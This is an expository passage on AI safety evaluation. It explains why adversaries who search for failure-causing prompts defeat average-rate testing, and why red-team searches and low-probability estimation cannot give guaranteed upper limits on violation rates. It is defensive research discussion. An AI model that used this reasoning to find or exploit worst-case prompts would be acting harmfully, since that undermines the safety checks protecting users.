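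An adversary can deliberately choose prompts that are likely to cause violations, so the average violation rate matters less than the highest rate among the prompts the adversary can find. Consider two systems. In the first, every prompt fails once in 100,000 outputs, so an adversary gains nothing by searching and needs about 100,000 attempts on average. In the second, one prompt in 100,000 always fails, so an adversary who knows that prompt needs only one attempt. Tests on randomly drawn prompts would produce the same results for both systems.

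Testers can also search for prompts that cause failures. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare to matter in ordinary use, and may miss others because the testers tried the wrong prompts. An unsuccessful search therefore does not put an upper limit on how often failures occur.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution that gives every input that could occur in deployment at least a tiny probability. If a prompt has probability w under this distribution and always leads to a violation, it adds w to the average violation rate, so an upper limit on that rate below w would rule it out. For any particular long prompt, w is so small that ordinary sampling could never establish such a limit, and existing methods for estimating very low probabilities do not provide guaranteed upper limits.
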